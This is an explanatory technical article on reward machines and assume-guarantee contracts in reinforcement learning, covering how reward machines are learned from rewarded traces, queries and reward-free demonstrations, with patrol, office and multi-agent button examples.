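# Learning reward machines and assume-guarantee contracts from demonstrations and observed data in multi-agent tasks

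## What are reward machines and assume-guarantee contracts?

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that tracks an agent's progress through a task and outputs a reward at each step based on that progress. Reward machines come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. An assume-guarantee contract states what one member of a team may assume about the others and what it must guarantee in return. Contracts come from the verification of computer systems, where engineers check a large design part by part. People can write both by hand, and researchers have developed ways to infer them from records of what agents do. Inference is harder when several agents act together.

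A readable account of an agent's task is useful because behaviour alone is hard to interpret. A trained policy is typically a large table or neural network that specifies an action for every situation but not the purpose behind it. A reward machine with four nodes is small enough for a person to read and check against the task they had in mind. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, also see a use for these machines in inferring the intentions of observed agents, including humans. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, describe writing the machines by hand as labour-intensive and prone to specification errors that can make a robot behave in unintended ways.

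### Rewards that depend on the past

Reinforcement learning usually models an agent's environment as a Markov decision process. This consists of a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a distribution μ₀ over starting states, a reward function r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to find a policy that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, regardless of how the agent reached that state.

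Many ordinary tasks do not meet the condition on rewards. A standard small example is the patrol task, in which an agent moves over a 4-by-4 grid divided into four rooms, A, B, C and D. It can step in the four compass directions, with a small chance of slipping into a neighbouring cell, and must visit the rooms in the order A, B, C, D, over and over. Suppose it earns 1 each time it completes a round and 0 otherwise. A step from a cell in room C to a cell in room D then earns 1 if the agent has come through A and B first, but 0 if it started in C. The state, action and next state are the same in both cases, so no function r(s, a, s′) can produce both rewards.

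A reward of this kind is non-Markovian. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) defines it as a function of the whole history of states and actions but keeps the transition probabilities Markovian, so the next state in the grid depends only on the current state and action.

### The machine and its labels

A reward machine supplies the missing memory in a compact form. In the notation of Shehab and colleagues it is a tuple (U, u_I, AP, δᵤ, δᵣ), with these parts:

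- U is a finite set of nodes. These are the machine's own states; the separate word keeps them apart from the states of the environment.
- u_I is the initial node.
- AP is the set of labels, the high-level events that the machine can read.
- δᵤ(u, ℓ) is the transition function, which gives the next node when label ℓ arrives at node u.
- δᵣ(u, ℓ) is the output function, which gives the reward for that same step.

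A labelling function L assigns a label to each state, so that every cell in room A has the label A. The reward machine takes these labels as input rather than the grid itself.

The patrol machine has four nodes. At u₀ room A comes next, at u₁ room B, at u₂ room C and at u₃ room D. The label of the next room moves the machine on, with D at u₃ leading back to u₀, and any other label leaves the node as it was. To match the rewards above, let D at u₃ give 1 and everything else 0. An agent that takes three steps' worth of cells in room A, then one in B and one in C, produces the label sequence AAABC, and the machine handles it like this:

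| Cell | Label | Node before | Node after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | A | u₀ | u₁ | 0 |
| a₂ | A | u₁ | u₁ | 0 |
| a₃ | A | u₁ | u₁ | 0 |
| b₄ | B | u₁ | u₂ | 0 |
| c₁ | C | u₂ | u₃ | 0 |

The sequence of nodes is u₀, u₁, u₁, u₁, u₂, u₃. It has six entries for five labels because the starting cell already counts as an input. Staying in room A does not change the node. If the agent now slips from C back into B, the machine stays at u₃, and the next visit to D still earns the reward.

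Definitions vary somewhat between papers, which matters when comparing methods. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), by the researchers who introduced the idea in 2018, gives a more general definition. Its labelling function takes a whole step (s, a, s′) and returns the set of all propositions true at that moment, and each node of the machine outputs a reward function instead of a number. The paper calls the variant that outputs numbers a simple reward machine and shows that it is a special case.

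Their running example also shows how easily a hand-written machine can go wrong. An agent in an office must fetch coffee and deliver it without stepping on any decorations. The machine has one node for "no coffee yet" and one for "carrying coffee". Reaching the office from the second node earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while stepping on a decoration at either node ends it with no reward. If the designer forgets the decorations, the machine still has two nodes and gives full reward to an agent that steps on them while delivering the coffee, and nothing in its form shows that a condition is missing.

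A reward machine cannot express every reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a machine with one node covers every Markovian reward. With more nodes, it can also distinguish histories that a finite set of regular expressions (patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition) can tell apart. A machine with eleven nodes can reward the tenth visit to a room, but no finite machine can count visits without limit. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* also requires the labels to preserve enough of the history to determine the reward. If rooms C and D had the same label, no machine reading those labels could enforce the patrol.

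### The product process

Combining the environment and the machine gives a new decision process, the product process, with the same actions and with states that are pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a node. The environment moves as before, and the current node and the label of the new state determine the new node, so action a leads from (s, u) to (s′, u′) with probability P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s′)), and with probability 0 otherwise. The reward for the step is δᵣ(u, L(s′)).

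Both expressions depend only on the current pair, the action and the next state, so the reward is Markovian again. In the patrol task the product has 16 × 4 = 64 pairs. The troublesome step from C to D is now several different steps. It earns 1 from a C cell paired with u₃ and 0 from the same cell paired with u₀. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that a policy on the product earns the same expected discounted return in the original problem, and vice versa. Ordinary learning algorithms therefore apply to the product without modification.

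A policy on the product can also choose different actions in the same cell. An agent in room B heads for C if the machine is at u₂ and for A if it is at u₀. An observer who can't see the node sees the agent turn left on one occasion and right on another, and this difference is the main clue to the machine when no rewards are recorded. It may not always distinguish one machine from another, because two machines can be policy-equivalent, meaning that their optimal policies look the same to such an observer.

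### Three agents and three buttons

The standard team example comes from *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Xu and colleagues, 2021). Three agents, A₁, A₂ and A₃, share a grid, and the team succeeds when A₁ reaches a goal location. A red region blocks A₁, a yellow region blocks A₂, and a green region blocks A₃. Pressing a button makes the region of the same colour passable. One agent can press the yellow or green button alone, but two agents must stand on the red button at the same time.

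The layout forces the agents to act in order. A₁ presses yellow, which lets A₂ cross to the green button. A₂ presses green, which lets A₃ through. A₂ and A₃ then stand on the red button together, and A₁ crosses the red region to the goal. Neary and colleagues describe this with eight events: a press of each of the three buttons, A₂ stepping onto or off the red button, A₃ doing the same, and A₁ reaching the goal. The team's reward machine has eight nodes, from the initial node u_I to u₇, and gives a reward of 1 only on the last transition, when the goal event occurs at u₆. The sequence yellow, green, A₂ on red, A₃ on red, red, goal completes the task, but its first three events alone do not. The middle nodes are there because either A₂ or A₃ may reach the red button first and may step off before the other arrives. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement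 Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) includes a version of this task among its benchmarks.

Treating the whole team as a single agent makes the numbers of joint states and joint actions grow exponentially with team size, and it requires every agent to communicate with a central controller at every step. Neary and colleagues instead give each agent a local event set, which contains the events it can observe. For A₁ these are yellow, red and goal. The green button is missing because, for A₁, it is only an intermediate step towards someone pressing red. An operation called projection then reduces the team's reward machine to the part that concerns each agent.

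### What a contract requires

A₁ needs its teammates to press the red button, and they need A₁ to press the yellow one. A contract states this dependence as a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption and G is a guarantee. Each is a condition on runs and defines the set of runs that meet it. A run satisfies the contract when A implies G, meaning that the assumption fails in that run or the guarantee holds. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ for the claim that component C guarantees G under assumption A.

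*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes an agent that issues refunds. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee is that the agent refunds only within the authorised limit. A customer's refund request is a trigger inside the guarantee, where it creates an obligation during the run. It is not part of the assumption, which covers what the agent's surroundings must provide.

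In the buttons task, one contract for A₁ would be:

- Assumption: if the yellow button goes down at some point in the run, so does the red one.
- Guarantee: A₁ presses yellow at some point and reaches the goal.

If A₁ presses yellow and A₂ never moves, the assumption fails, so A₁ keeps its contract even though the team fails. If A₂ and A₃ press red but A₁ never goes to the goal, the assumption holds and the guarantee fails, so A₁ breaks its contract. A₁ also breaks its contract if it never moves, because the assumption is true by default when yellow isn't pressed, and the guarantee fails.

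The "if" in the assumption matters. If the assumption were simply "someone presses red", A₁ could satisfy the contract by doing nothing, since nobody can get to red without yellow. With equally simple contracts for the other two (A₂ acts if yellow is pressed, A₃ acts if green is), the whole team could stand still for ever without violating any of the three contracts. *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in a network of traffic lights, where each junction guarantees short queues provided its neighbours' queues are short. If every junction is already jammed, every assumption is false and no contract is violated. The classic remedy for conditions of this kind is induction over time, where all junctions start with short queues and each guarantees short queues at the next step if its neighbours have them now.

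Authors define contracts differently. Kazemi and colleagues write them as implications. In one of their tests, two agents swap places on a 4 by 3 grid without colliding, and each agent guarantees that, given what it knows of the other's path, it will eventually reach its target. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a contract is a list of obligations, one per agent, and each agent assumes that all the others meet theirs. Klukas and Neary's contract specifies a subtask, an automaton that tracks it, a time limit and minimum probability of success for each event, and a rule for which event the team attempts next. Choosing the assumption is a separate problem. Verification researchers often look for the weakest assumption, which is the most permissive condition on a component's surroundings under which the component still does its job.

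### What a learner may have to go on

How hard it is to infer any of this depends heavily on what the records contain. The easiest case is a set of traces with rewards. For the patrol task, a trace might be A 0, B 0, C 0, D 1, and the learner looks for a machine that gives the right reward at every step of every trace. If another trace is C 0, D 0, the machine must have been at different nodes when it reached D, because D earned 1 in the first trace and 0 in the second.

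A learner may instead be able to question a teacher. In L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, the learner uses two kinds of query. In a membership query, it asks whether a particular sequence belongs to the target, for instance whether the sequence completes the task. In an equivalence query, it proposes a whole machine and asks whether the machine is correct. If not, the teacher gives a counterexample. This approach is powerful if a person or program can answer the queries. When a task is defined only by an expert's habits, equivalence queries may be very hard to answer reliably.

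Demonstrations are recorded runs of an agent that the learner assumes acts well. They contain states and actions but no rewards. In Shehab and colleagues' setting, each data point consists of the labels so far, the current state and the action taken there, while the node remains hidden. Their 2026 work also removes the labels. The learner starts from sequences of raw grid cells and the agent's action probabilities after each sequence, and has to discover which cells belong to the same room and the order of the patrol.

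A team's joint recording lists the states and actions of several agents, or just the events they cause, side by side. In the buttons task, the team's log of a successful run has at least six entries, but A₁'s own log of the same run can be as short as yellow, red, goal, with no sign that a green button exists. Even the team's log shows only the order of events. Yellow comes before green in every successful run, but that order alone does not show whether A₂ needed the yellow press or just happened to move after it.

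## How is a reward machine learned when the rewards are observed?

When the traces include rewards, the usual aim is to find the machine with the fewest nodes that reproduces all the rewards. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, describe this preference for small machines as a form of Occam's razor. Some preference of this kind is necessary because a learner could otherwise give every recorded history its own node. The resulting machine would reproduce all the recorded rewards but predict nothing about new sequences.

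### The smallest machine that fits

Take the office task of fetching coffee and delivering it, without the decorations. There are two labels, c for reaching the coffee machine and o for reaching the office, and steps where neither happens don't matter. A delivery earns 1 and ends the episode. Suppose the learner has four traces:

| Trace | What it shows |
|---|---|
| o 0 | At the initial node u₀, o gives 0. |
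| c 0, o 1 | c leads from u₀ to a second node u₁, where o gives 1. |
| o 0, c 0, o 1 | Coffee and a delivery still earn 1 after a wasted trip to the office. This fits a machine that stays at u₀ on o, but also one that moves to u₁. |
| o 0, o 0 | The machine stays at u₀ on o, because a second o at u₁ would give 1. |

One node is too few, because a one-node machine always gives the same reward for o, and the first two traces have different rewards for o. Two nodes are enough. A tree with a node for every history in the table would have seven.

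None of the four traces contains a second coffee, so they don't determine what the machine does when the agent picks up another cup. It might stay at u₁, or it might return to u₀ as if the agent had dropped the first. Both versions have two nodes and match all the traces. Telling them apart would require a trace such as c 0, c 0, o 1.

To automate the search, researchers often turn the question "does a machine with n nodes fit these traces?" into a logical formula and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy such a formula. Neider, Gaglione and colleagues (2021), in *Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment*, use three groups of variables:

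- d(p, ℓ, q) is true if label ℓ leads from node p to node q.
- o(p, ℓ, r) is true if label ℓ at node p gives reward r.
- x(λ, q) is true if the machine is at node q after the label sequence λ.

The formula requires exactly one next node and one reward for each node and label. It also requires every run to start at the initial node and follow the transitions, and every output to equal the recorded reward. For the four traces and n = 2, the formula has 8 + 8 + 14 = 30 variables. The program tries n = 1 first, and the solver finds no solution. It then tries n = 2, and the solution defines the machine. Because the program tries values of n in increasing order, the first solution it finds gives a smallest machine.

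Xu and colleagues use a 1978 result by E. M. Gold to show that deciding whether a reward machine with at most k nodes fits a given sample is NP-complete. This means that a proposed machine is quick to check, and that a polynomial-time method for finding one would give polynomial-time methods for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists, so the result doesn't show that the search must take exponential time.

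Xu and colleagues found that SAT solvers don't scale to large samples, so they also use a faster method that starts from the tree of histories and merges nodes, undoing any merge that contradicts a recorded reward. On the four traces, it can't merge the start of the tree with the node after c, since o gives a reward of 0 at one and 1 at the other. It can merge the start with the node after o, and ends up with the same two-node machine. The method runs in time polynomial in the size of the sample, but it doesn't guarantee the smallest machine.

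### Learning the machine while acting

Xu and colleagues' algorithm, JIRP, does not need a sample to start with. The agent collects one while it learns how to act:

1. Start with any hypothesis machine and a table of action values for each of its nodes.
2. Run an episode. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value in the current node's table and sometimes takes a random one. After each step it updates the tables of all the nodes, using the machine to work out what the same step would have earned at the others.
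3. Compare the rewards from the episode with the machine's outputs. If they agree, return to step 2.
4. If they differ, add the trace to the sample as a counterexample, infer a new minimal machine that fits the whole sample, reset the tables and return to step 2.

In the office task, suppose the first hypothesis has one node and never gives a reward. The agent wanders until it happens to deliver a coffee, which produces the trace c 0, o 1. The smallest machine that fits this trace still has one node, and it gives 1 for any visit to the office. The agent learns to walk straight to the office and earns 0, which gives it a second counterexample. The next machine has two nodes. If it wrongly moves to u₁ on o, the agent may learn to visit the office twice, which will disprove that machine too.

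Errors that overstate the reward tend to get corrected in this way, because the agent tries to collect it. Errors that understate it can last much longer. If the machine returns to u₀ on a second coffee, the agent has no reason to pick up a second cup and will discover the mistake only if it does so while exploring at random.

The proof that the hypotheses eventually stop changing relies on each one being minimal. Every new machine fits all the earlier counterexamples, so a refuted machine never comes back. The true machine fits every possible sample, so a minimal hypothesis never has more nodes than the true one, and there are only finitely many machines of that size or smaller. The last hypothesis gives the right reward for every label sequence that can occur in the environment, if episodes are long enough to expose any remaining difference. Xu and colleagues prove that 2^(|S|+1) · (|U|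 + 1) − 1 steps are enough, where |S| is the number of states and |U| the number of nodes in the true machine. For the patrol task, with 16 cells and four nodes, that is 655,359 steps per episode. Their experiments used episodes of 100 to 1,000 steps and the node-merging method, which the guarantee does not cover, so the theorem can't explain the results.

JIRP still outperformed two baselines in three tasks. In the first, a simulated car had to reach a destination while stopping for exactly one time unit at intersections on ordinary roads and not stopping on priority roads. JIRP found optimal policies within 100,000 training steps, while the baselines stayed near zero reward for up to two million. In an office world, JIRP needed 150,000 steps to find optimal policies, and the baselines reached 60% of the optimal reward within 200,000. In a grid world based on Minecraft, JIRP needed 400,000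 steps, and the baselines reached 50% within 600,000. One baseline was a hierarchical learner. The other recorded which labels had occurred but not their order, a serious handicap in a task such as visiting the office, the coffee machine, the office again and then the mail room.

Neider and colleagues measured how long inference takes on a task where an agent had to visit four locations in order (b, d, b again, then g). Without advice, the median run spent 149 seconds inferring machines and took 454,500 training steps to converge. The researchers then let a user supply advice as small automata that mark which label sequences might earn a reward. When the advice specified the whole order, inference took 0.5 seconds and training took 142,500 steps. Advice that specified only the final location increased inference time but still reduced the number of training steps. The algorithm discards advice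 that a trace contradicts, so bad advice slows learning but does not prevent it.

### Asking questions with L*

JIRP has to wait for informative traces to turn up, whereas an active learner asks for them. L* keeps a table with label sequences as rows and possible continuations as columns, and it fills in each entry with a membership query. In Angluin's version the answer is yes or no. For the office task, let each entry be the reward for the last label:

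| Labels so far | then c | then o |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 |
| o | 0 | 0 |
| c, c | 0 | 1 |

Two sequences with the same row lead to the same node, as far as the learner can tell from the table. The empty sequence and o have the same row, which gives u₀. The row for c is different and gives u₁, so the learner must also query what follows c, which adds the row for c, c. (The sequence c, o has no row because it ends the episode.) The table is now closed, meaning that adding one more label to a known node always leads to a row the learner already has. The table must also be consistent, meaning that sequences with equal rows still have equal rows after the same label is added to each. The learner then builds a machine from the table and submits it in an equivalence query. If the machine is wrong, the learner uses the counterexample to add rows to the table and continues the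 process.

Eight membership queries were enough here, including c, c, o, the case that the four traces left open. In general, L* needs only a polynomial number of queries. This is compatible with the NP-completeness result, which concerns a learner limited to a fixed sample.

*Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies two obstacles to answering the learner's queries. An agent can't look up the reward for c, c, o, because it has to make those labels occur in that order. There is also no teacher available to confirm that a machine is correct. The usual substitute for an equivalence query is to keep acting on the hypothesized machine until a reward contradicts it.

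Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, prove that this substitute works in the limit. Their agent converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 if a finite automaton can capture the reward, the underlying learning algorithm converges, and every action keeps some minimum probability in every state. At any given moment, though, the agent may have found no counterexample only because it hasn't explored enough.

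In *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020) have the agent learn two sets of action values, one to guide it towards the label sequences in L*'s membership queries and one to earn reward under the current hypothesis. In an office world and a Minecraft world, their method reached an optimal policy at least 88.8% faster than competing methods, including JIRP, some of which did not converge in some tasks. An agent in a grid world can produce most short label sequences when it needs to, but membership queries would be much harder to answer in an environment where some events are rare or outside the agent's control.

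### When matching the rewards is the wrong aim

All these methods look for a machine that reproduces the rewards. That is reasonable if the agent sees the full state of the environment, but if part of the state is hidden, a machine can match every reward and still be useless. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) shows this with the cookie domain, in which an orange, a blue and a green room open off a hallway. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the blue or green room, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for eating it. The agent sees only the room it is in. The labels give the room's colour, whether it contains a cookie, and whether the agent has just pressed the button or eaten a cookie.

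A reward machine with one node can match the rewards, which are 1 for eating a cookie and 0 for everything else. Once a learner such as JIRP has found this machine, it can't encounter a counterexample. But an agent in the hallway needs to know whether it has pressed the button and whether it has found the blue room empty, and the one-node machine records neither.

Neider and colleagues ran into the same problem with a simulated taxi carrying a passenger from location A to location B. The label for "passenger at B" occurs exactly when the taxi succeeds, so the smallest machine depends only on that label. Without advice, their algorithm inferred this machine once, found no counterexample and never reached the optimal reward. It succeeded when the advice included the label for the taxi being at A with no passenger there, which appears after the pick-up. The new machine had an extra node that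 recorded the pick-up.

One alternative is to look for the machine whose best policy earns the most. Three nodes are enough for the cookie domain under this criterion: press the button, try the blue room, then try the green room. Comparing candidates in this way means solving a reinforcement learning problem for each one, which Toro Icarte and colleagues expect to be too expensive. They aim for good predictions instead. They call a machine perfect if, for every history that can occur,

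Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ) = Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, xₜ, aₜ),

where oₜ is the observation, aₜ the action, rₜ the reward and xₜ the node at step t. The current observation, node and action then predict the next observation and reward as well as the whole history does. An optimal policy based on a perfect machine is also optimal for the original problem. In the cookie domain, a perfect machine has four nodes: no cookie, a cookie in one of the two rooms, a cookie in the green room, and a cookie in the blue room.

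Estimating these probabilities directly would take a lot of computation, especially if the observations are images, so the learner works with labels. For each node u and label σ, let N(u, σ) be the set of labels that immediately follow σ at node u anywhere in the traces. The learner chooses the machine that minimises the sum of log |N(xₜ, σₜ)| over all steps, where xₜ and σₜ are the node and label at step t. The user sets a maximum number of nodes, because extra nodes never make the predictions worse.

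This objective favours useful memory because remembering where the cookie is leaves fewer labels possible at the next step. With one node, five labels are possible when the agent leaves the hallway: the orange room, the blue room with or without a cookie, and the green room with or without a cookie. Each such step adds log 5 ≈ 1.61 to the objective being minimised. At the node for "cookie in the green room", only three labels are possible (orange, blue without a cookie, green with one), so the step adds log 3 ≈ 1.10. The search does not use rewards. The learner fills them in afterwards, using the average reward for each node and label.

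Toro Icarte and colleagues tested four ways of solving this optimisation problem on 120 instances. Simple local search, which changes one transition at a time and restarts when stuck, found the best solution or tied for it in 85 of them. When combined with policy learning, the method reached an optimal policy in the cookie domain and came close in another test where a symbol seen earlier determines the goal. Four deep learning baselines, three of which used recurrent neural networks as memory, made little progress. The comparison favoured the baselines, because the plots show their best runs but the new method's median run.

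The objective depends on which labels can come next, but not on how likely they are. Toro Icarte and colleagues give an example where this fails. An unseen force usually pushes the agent down when it tries to move up towards a cookie, and a button turns the force off. The agent should press the button first, so it needs to remember whether it has. But pressing the button doesn't change which labels can come next, so a machine that doesn't record the press can score just as well as one that does.

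### Noisy rewards

Exact matching also fails when rewards are noisy. If an agent sells the same ore twice and earns 1 the first time and 0.95 the second, the same label sequence has two different rewards, and no reward machine fits both. Even without such a conflict, the learner will add nodes to fit the noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025), which extends a 2022 conference paper, lets each transition output a probability distribution over rewards. An optimal policy depends only on the mean of each distribution, so the learner needs to recover only the means.

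Their algorithm requires a bound ε on the noise. A trace fits a machine if every reward lies within ε of the machine's mean for that step. The search then resembles the SAT encoding above, except that each output is a real number and the condition |mean − reward| ≤ ε replaces equality. When a counterexample arrives, the algorithm first tries to repair the machine by shifting its means, and searches for a new structure only if no shift works. Finally, it sets each mean to the midpoint between the largest and smallest rewards recorded for that transition, or to the average of all the rewards recorded for it if the noise isn't symmetric.

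The convergence proof assumes that noise doesn't hide real differences between rewards. For example, rewards spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.2 have a mean of 0.15, and rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5, but both fit inside a single interval of width 1. If ε is 0.5, the learner can't tell them apart.

Corazza and colleagues ran each algorithm ten times on two tasks. In a mining task, the agent had to find equipment, then ore, then the market, where prices varied. The new algorithm reached an optimal policy faster than a simpler approach that replays each counterexample 20 times and averages the rewards. JIRP timed out because it kept inferring larger machines. In a farming task, the simpler approach also got stuck, because the agent rarely saw the same trajectory again and could not collect even five repeats. Without noise, all three did equally well. The new algorithm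 handles noise only in the rewards and assumes that the agent reads every label correctly.

### Tasks about many objects

Ordinary reward machines also become very large when a task refers to a whole class of objects. Suppose an agent must visit every yellow checkpoint, in any order, and then go to a goal. With n yellow checkpoints, an ordinary machine must distinguish the 2ⁿ subsets that the agent might have visited, or 64 subsets for six checkpoints. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) labels transitions with first-order logic formulas, which can refer to "all" or "some" objects with a given property. The condition "all yellow checkpoints visited" then takes one transition. The labelling function must supply each checkpoint's colour as well as its identity.

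The learner receives traces that reached the goal and traces that didn't. It uses a logic-based learning program to find a small set of rules under which only the successful traces reach the machine's accepting node, and new counterexamples trigger another search, as in JIRP. The times below are for the final search in each task, with a limit of one hour:

| Task | Ordinary machine | First-order machine |
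|---|---|---|
| All yellow checkpoints, then the goal | 16.3 s | 1.0 s |
| Any green checkpoint except one, then the goal, avoiding lava | 0.6 s | 0.5 s |
| Any blue checkpoint, all yellow ones, checkpoint 7, then the goal | timed out | 12.8 s |

The advantage is largest in tasks that use "all". In the green task, both kinds of machine have the same number of nodes and take about as long to learn. Ardon and colleagues also took a machine learned in a grid with two yellow checkpoints and reused it in grids with four and six. Because they trained a separate policy for each node, they only had to retrain the policy for visiting the yellow checkpoints, which was considerably faster than starting again.

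The agent still has to remember which checkpoints it has visited, so Ardon and colleagues add one bit to its state for each yellow checkpoint. With six checkpoints, the policy at that node has to handle 64 combinations. First-order logic makes the machine easier to infer and read, but much of the agent's control problem remains.

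## How is a reward machine learned from demonstrations without rewards?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward from demonstrations. Most methods infer a Markovian reward, which can't describe a task like the patrol. To recover a reward machine, the learner has to infer its nodes, transitions and outputs without seeing any of them. The learner's only evidence is the agent's actions, especially when the agent acts differently on different visits to the same state.

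### Early methods

The first attempts to build reward machines from demonstrations made little use of this evidence. *Disentangled Planning and Control in Vision Based Robotics via Reward Machines* (Camacho, Varley and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot arm that places three coloured blocks on matching plates. Detectors report 15 yes-or-no features of each scene, such as whether the gripper holds a block. Each combination of features that appears in the demonstrations becomes a node. The machine gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and smaller rewards for getting closer to it. This method assumes that the task is Markovian. For the patrol, it would produce one node per room, and the machine would move to the node for B whenever the agent entered room B, so it couldn't distinguish an agent that had come through A from one that started in B.

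In *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) replaced the detectors with clusters of similar video frames. They reasoned that experts pass through sub-goals more often than through other states. Each cluster becomes a node. One demonstration was enough for stacking three blocks in a fixed order, and six for placing three blocks in any order. The node still depends only on the last sub-goal reached, so this method would also fail on the patrol.

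*Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz, 2022) had already tackled tasks that need memory. Its method first finds nodes and transitions with the objective of Toro Icarte and colleagues, which scores a machine by how well it narrows down the next label. It then fits a reward to each node and label. Predicting labels works here because an expert's next label depends on what the expert is trying to do. For example, an expert in room B that has come through A will usually go on to C. The method learned four multi-step tasks in an office world, including a patrol, while two standard methods for Markovian rewards failed on all four. The second stage assumes that the first has found a perfect machine, but the method doesn't check this.

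### The demonstrator

Shehab and colleagues instead read the machine's structure directly from the agent's choice of actions, and they prove when this is enough. They assume that the observer knows the environment's transition probabilities and the labelling function. The demonstrator knows its current node and maximises

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(s̄ₜ, aₜ, s̄ₜ₊₁) + λH(π(· | s̄ₜ)) ) ],

where s̄ₜ = (sₜ, uₜ) is a state of the product process and H(π(· | s̄)) = −Σₐ π(a | s̄) log π(a | s̄) is the entropy of the agent's choice. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely, so the agent gives up some reward to keep its behaviour varied. The parameter λ > 0 sets how much.

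The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

π(a | s, u) = exp((Q(s, u, a) − V(s, u)) / λ).

Here Q is the expected return, including future entropy, of taking action a and then acting optimally. V is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With λ = 1, the value used in the experiments with known policies, an action whose Q is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

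This assumption makes the best policy unique, so each machine produces exactly one pattern of behaviour. It also gives every action a positive probability, so with enough runs the observer will see what the demonstrator does after every possible detour. An agent that always took the single best action might never show this.

### Prefix tree policies and negative examples

The demonstrator's policy depends on the node, which the observer can't see, so Shehab and colleagues rewrite it in terms of the label history. The prefix tree policy is

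π_PTP(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, δᵤ*(u_I, σ)),

where σ is the sequence of labels so far, including the label of s, and δᵤ*(u_I, σ) is the node that the machine reaches from u_I after reading σ. The possible label sequences form a tree that branches with each new label, hence the name. The observer can estimate the left side by counting actions, without knowing the node on the right.

Take a single cell in room B of the patrol grid. The agent may be there after several different histories:

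| Labels so far | Hidden node | Where the agent is heading |
|---|---|---|
| B | u₀ | A |
| A, B | u₂ | C |
| A, B, C, B | u₃ | D |

By the main lemma, if π_PTP(a | s, σ) ≠ π_PTP(a | s, σ′) for some state s and action a, then σ and σ′ lead to different nodes of the reward machine.

If σ and σ′ led to the same node u, both probabilities would equal π(a | s, u), which contradicts the assumption that they differ.

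A pair of histories like this is a negative example. The three histories in the table give three negative examples, so the machine needs at least three nodes. Node u₁ is missing from the table because the label B moves the machine from u₁ to u₂, but it can be inferred from histories that end in other rooms.

The converse of the lemma is false. If an agent acts the same way after two histories, the machine may be at the same node or at two nodes with the same policy. The observer therefore never gets proof that two histories lead to the same node, and merges them only because it prefers small machines.

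The lemma assumes that the agent's actions depend only on the state and the node, not that the agent is optimal. An imperfect expert can therefore still reveal the right nodes. But the learner may also add nodes that have nothing to do with the task. For example, if a demonstrator gets tired and behaves differently after long histories, the learner will record negative examples and may add nodes for tiredness.

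### Encoding the search

As with recorded rewards, a SAT solver searches for a machine with n nodes, but the formula now needs only the variables for transitions. The variable b(i, k, j) is true if label k leads from node i to node j. For the patrol, with four nodes and four labels, that makes 64 variables. There are no variables for outputs because the data contain no rewards to match. The constraints are:

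- **Determinism:** a label leads from a node to at most one next node.
- **Full specification:** every label leads somewhere from every node.
- **Negative examples:** the two histories in each negative example end at different nodes.
- **Non-stuttering (optional):** if label k leads into node j, then k at node j leaves the machine there.

To write the third constraint, Shehab and colleagues collect the variables for label k into a matrix B(k), with b(i, k, j) in row i and column j. The vector e₁ has a 1 for the initial node and 0 elsewhere. For a history σ = k₁, k₂, …, k_m, the vector

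v(σ) = B(k_m)ᵀ ⋯ B(k₂)ᵀ B(k₁)ᵀ e₁

has a single 1, at the node where σ ends. The constraint says that v(σ) and v(σ′) never have a 1 in the same position. In the true patrol machine, v(B) = (1, 0, 0, 0) and v(A, B) = (0, 0, 1, 0), which satisfies the constraint. In a machine with one node, both vectors are (1), so a single negative example is enough to rule it out.

The non-stuttering constraint suits tasks where the length of each stage doesn't matter. In the patrol, AAABC and ABC lead to the same node, so the learner can drop repeated labels and keep only the shortest version of each negative example. The constraint would be wrong for the simulated car of Xu and colleagues, which had to stop at intersections for exactly one time unit. Data can show that the constraint is wrong, because no non-stuttering machine fits if an agent acts differently in the same state after AB and after AAB.

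The full procedure has five steps:

1. Collect the negative examples from all histories up to a chosen length.
2. Ask the solver for a machine with one node, then two, and so on until it finds one.
3. Read the transitions from the solution.
4. Give each pair of state and node the action probabilities that the demonstrator showed in that state after a history leading to that node.
5. Find outputs that make this policy optimal.

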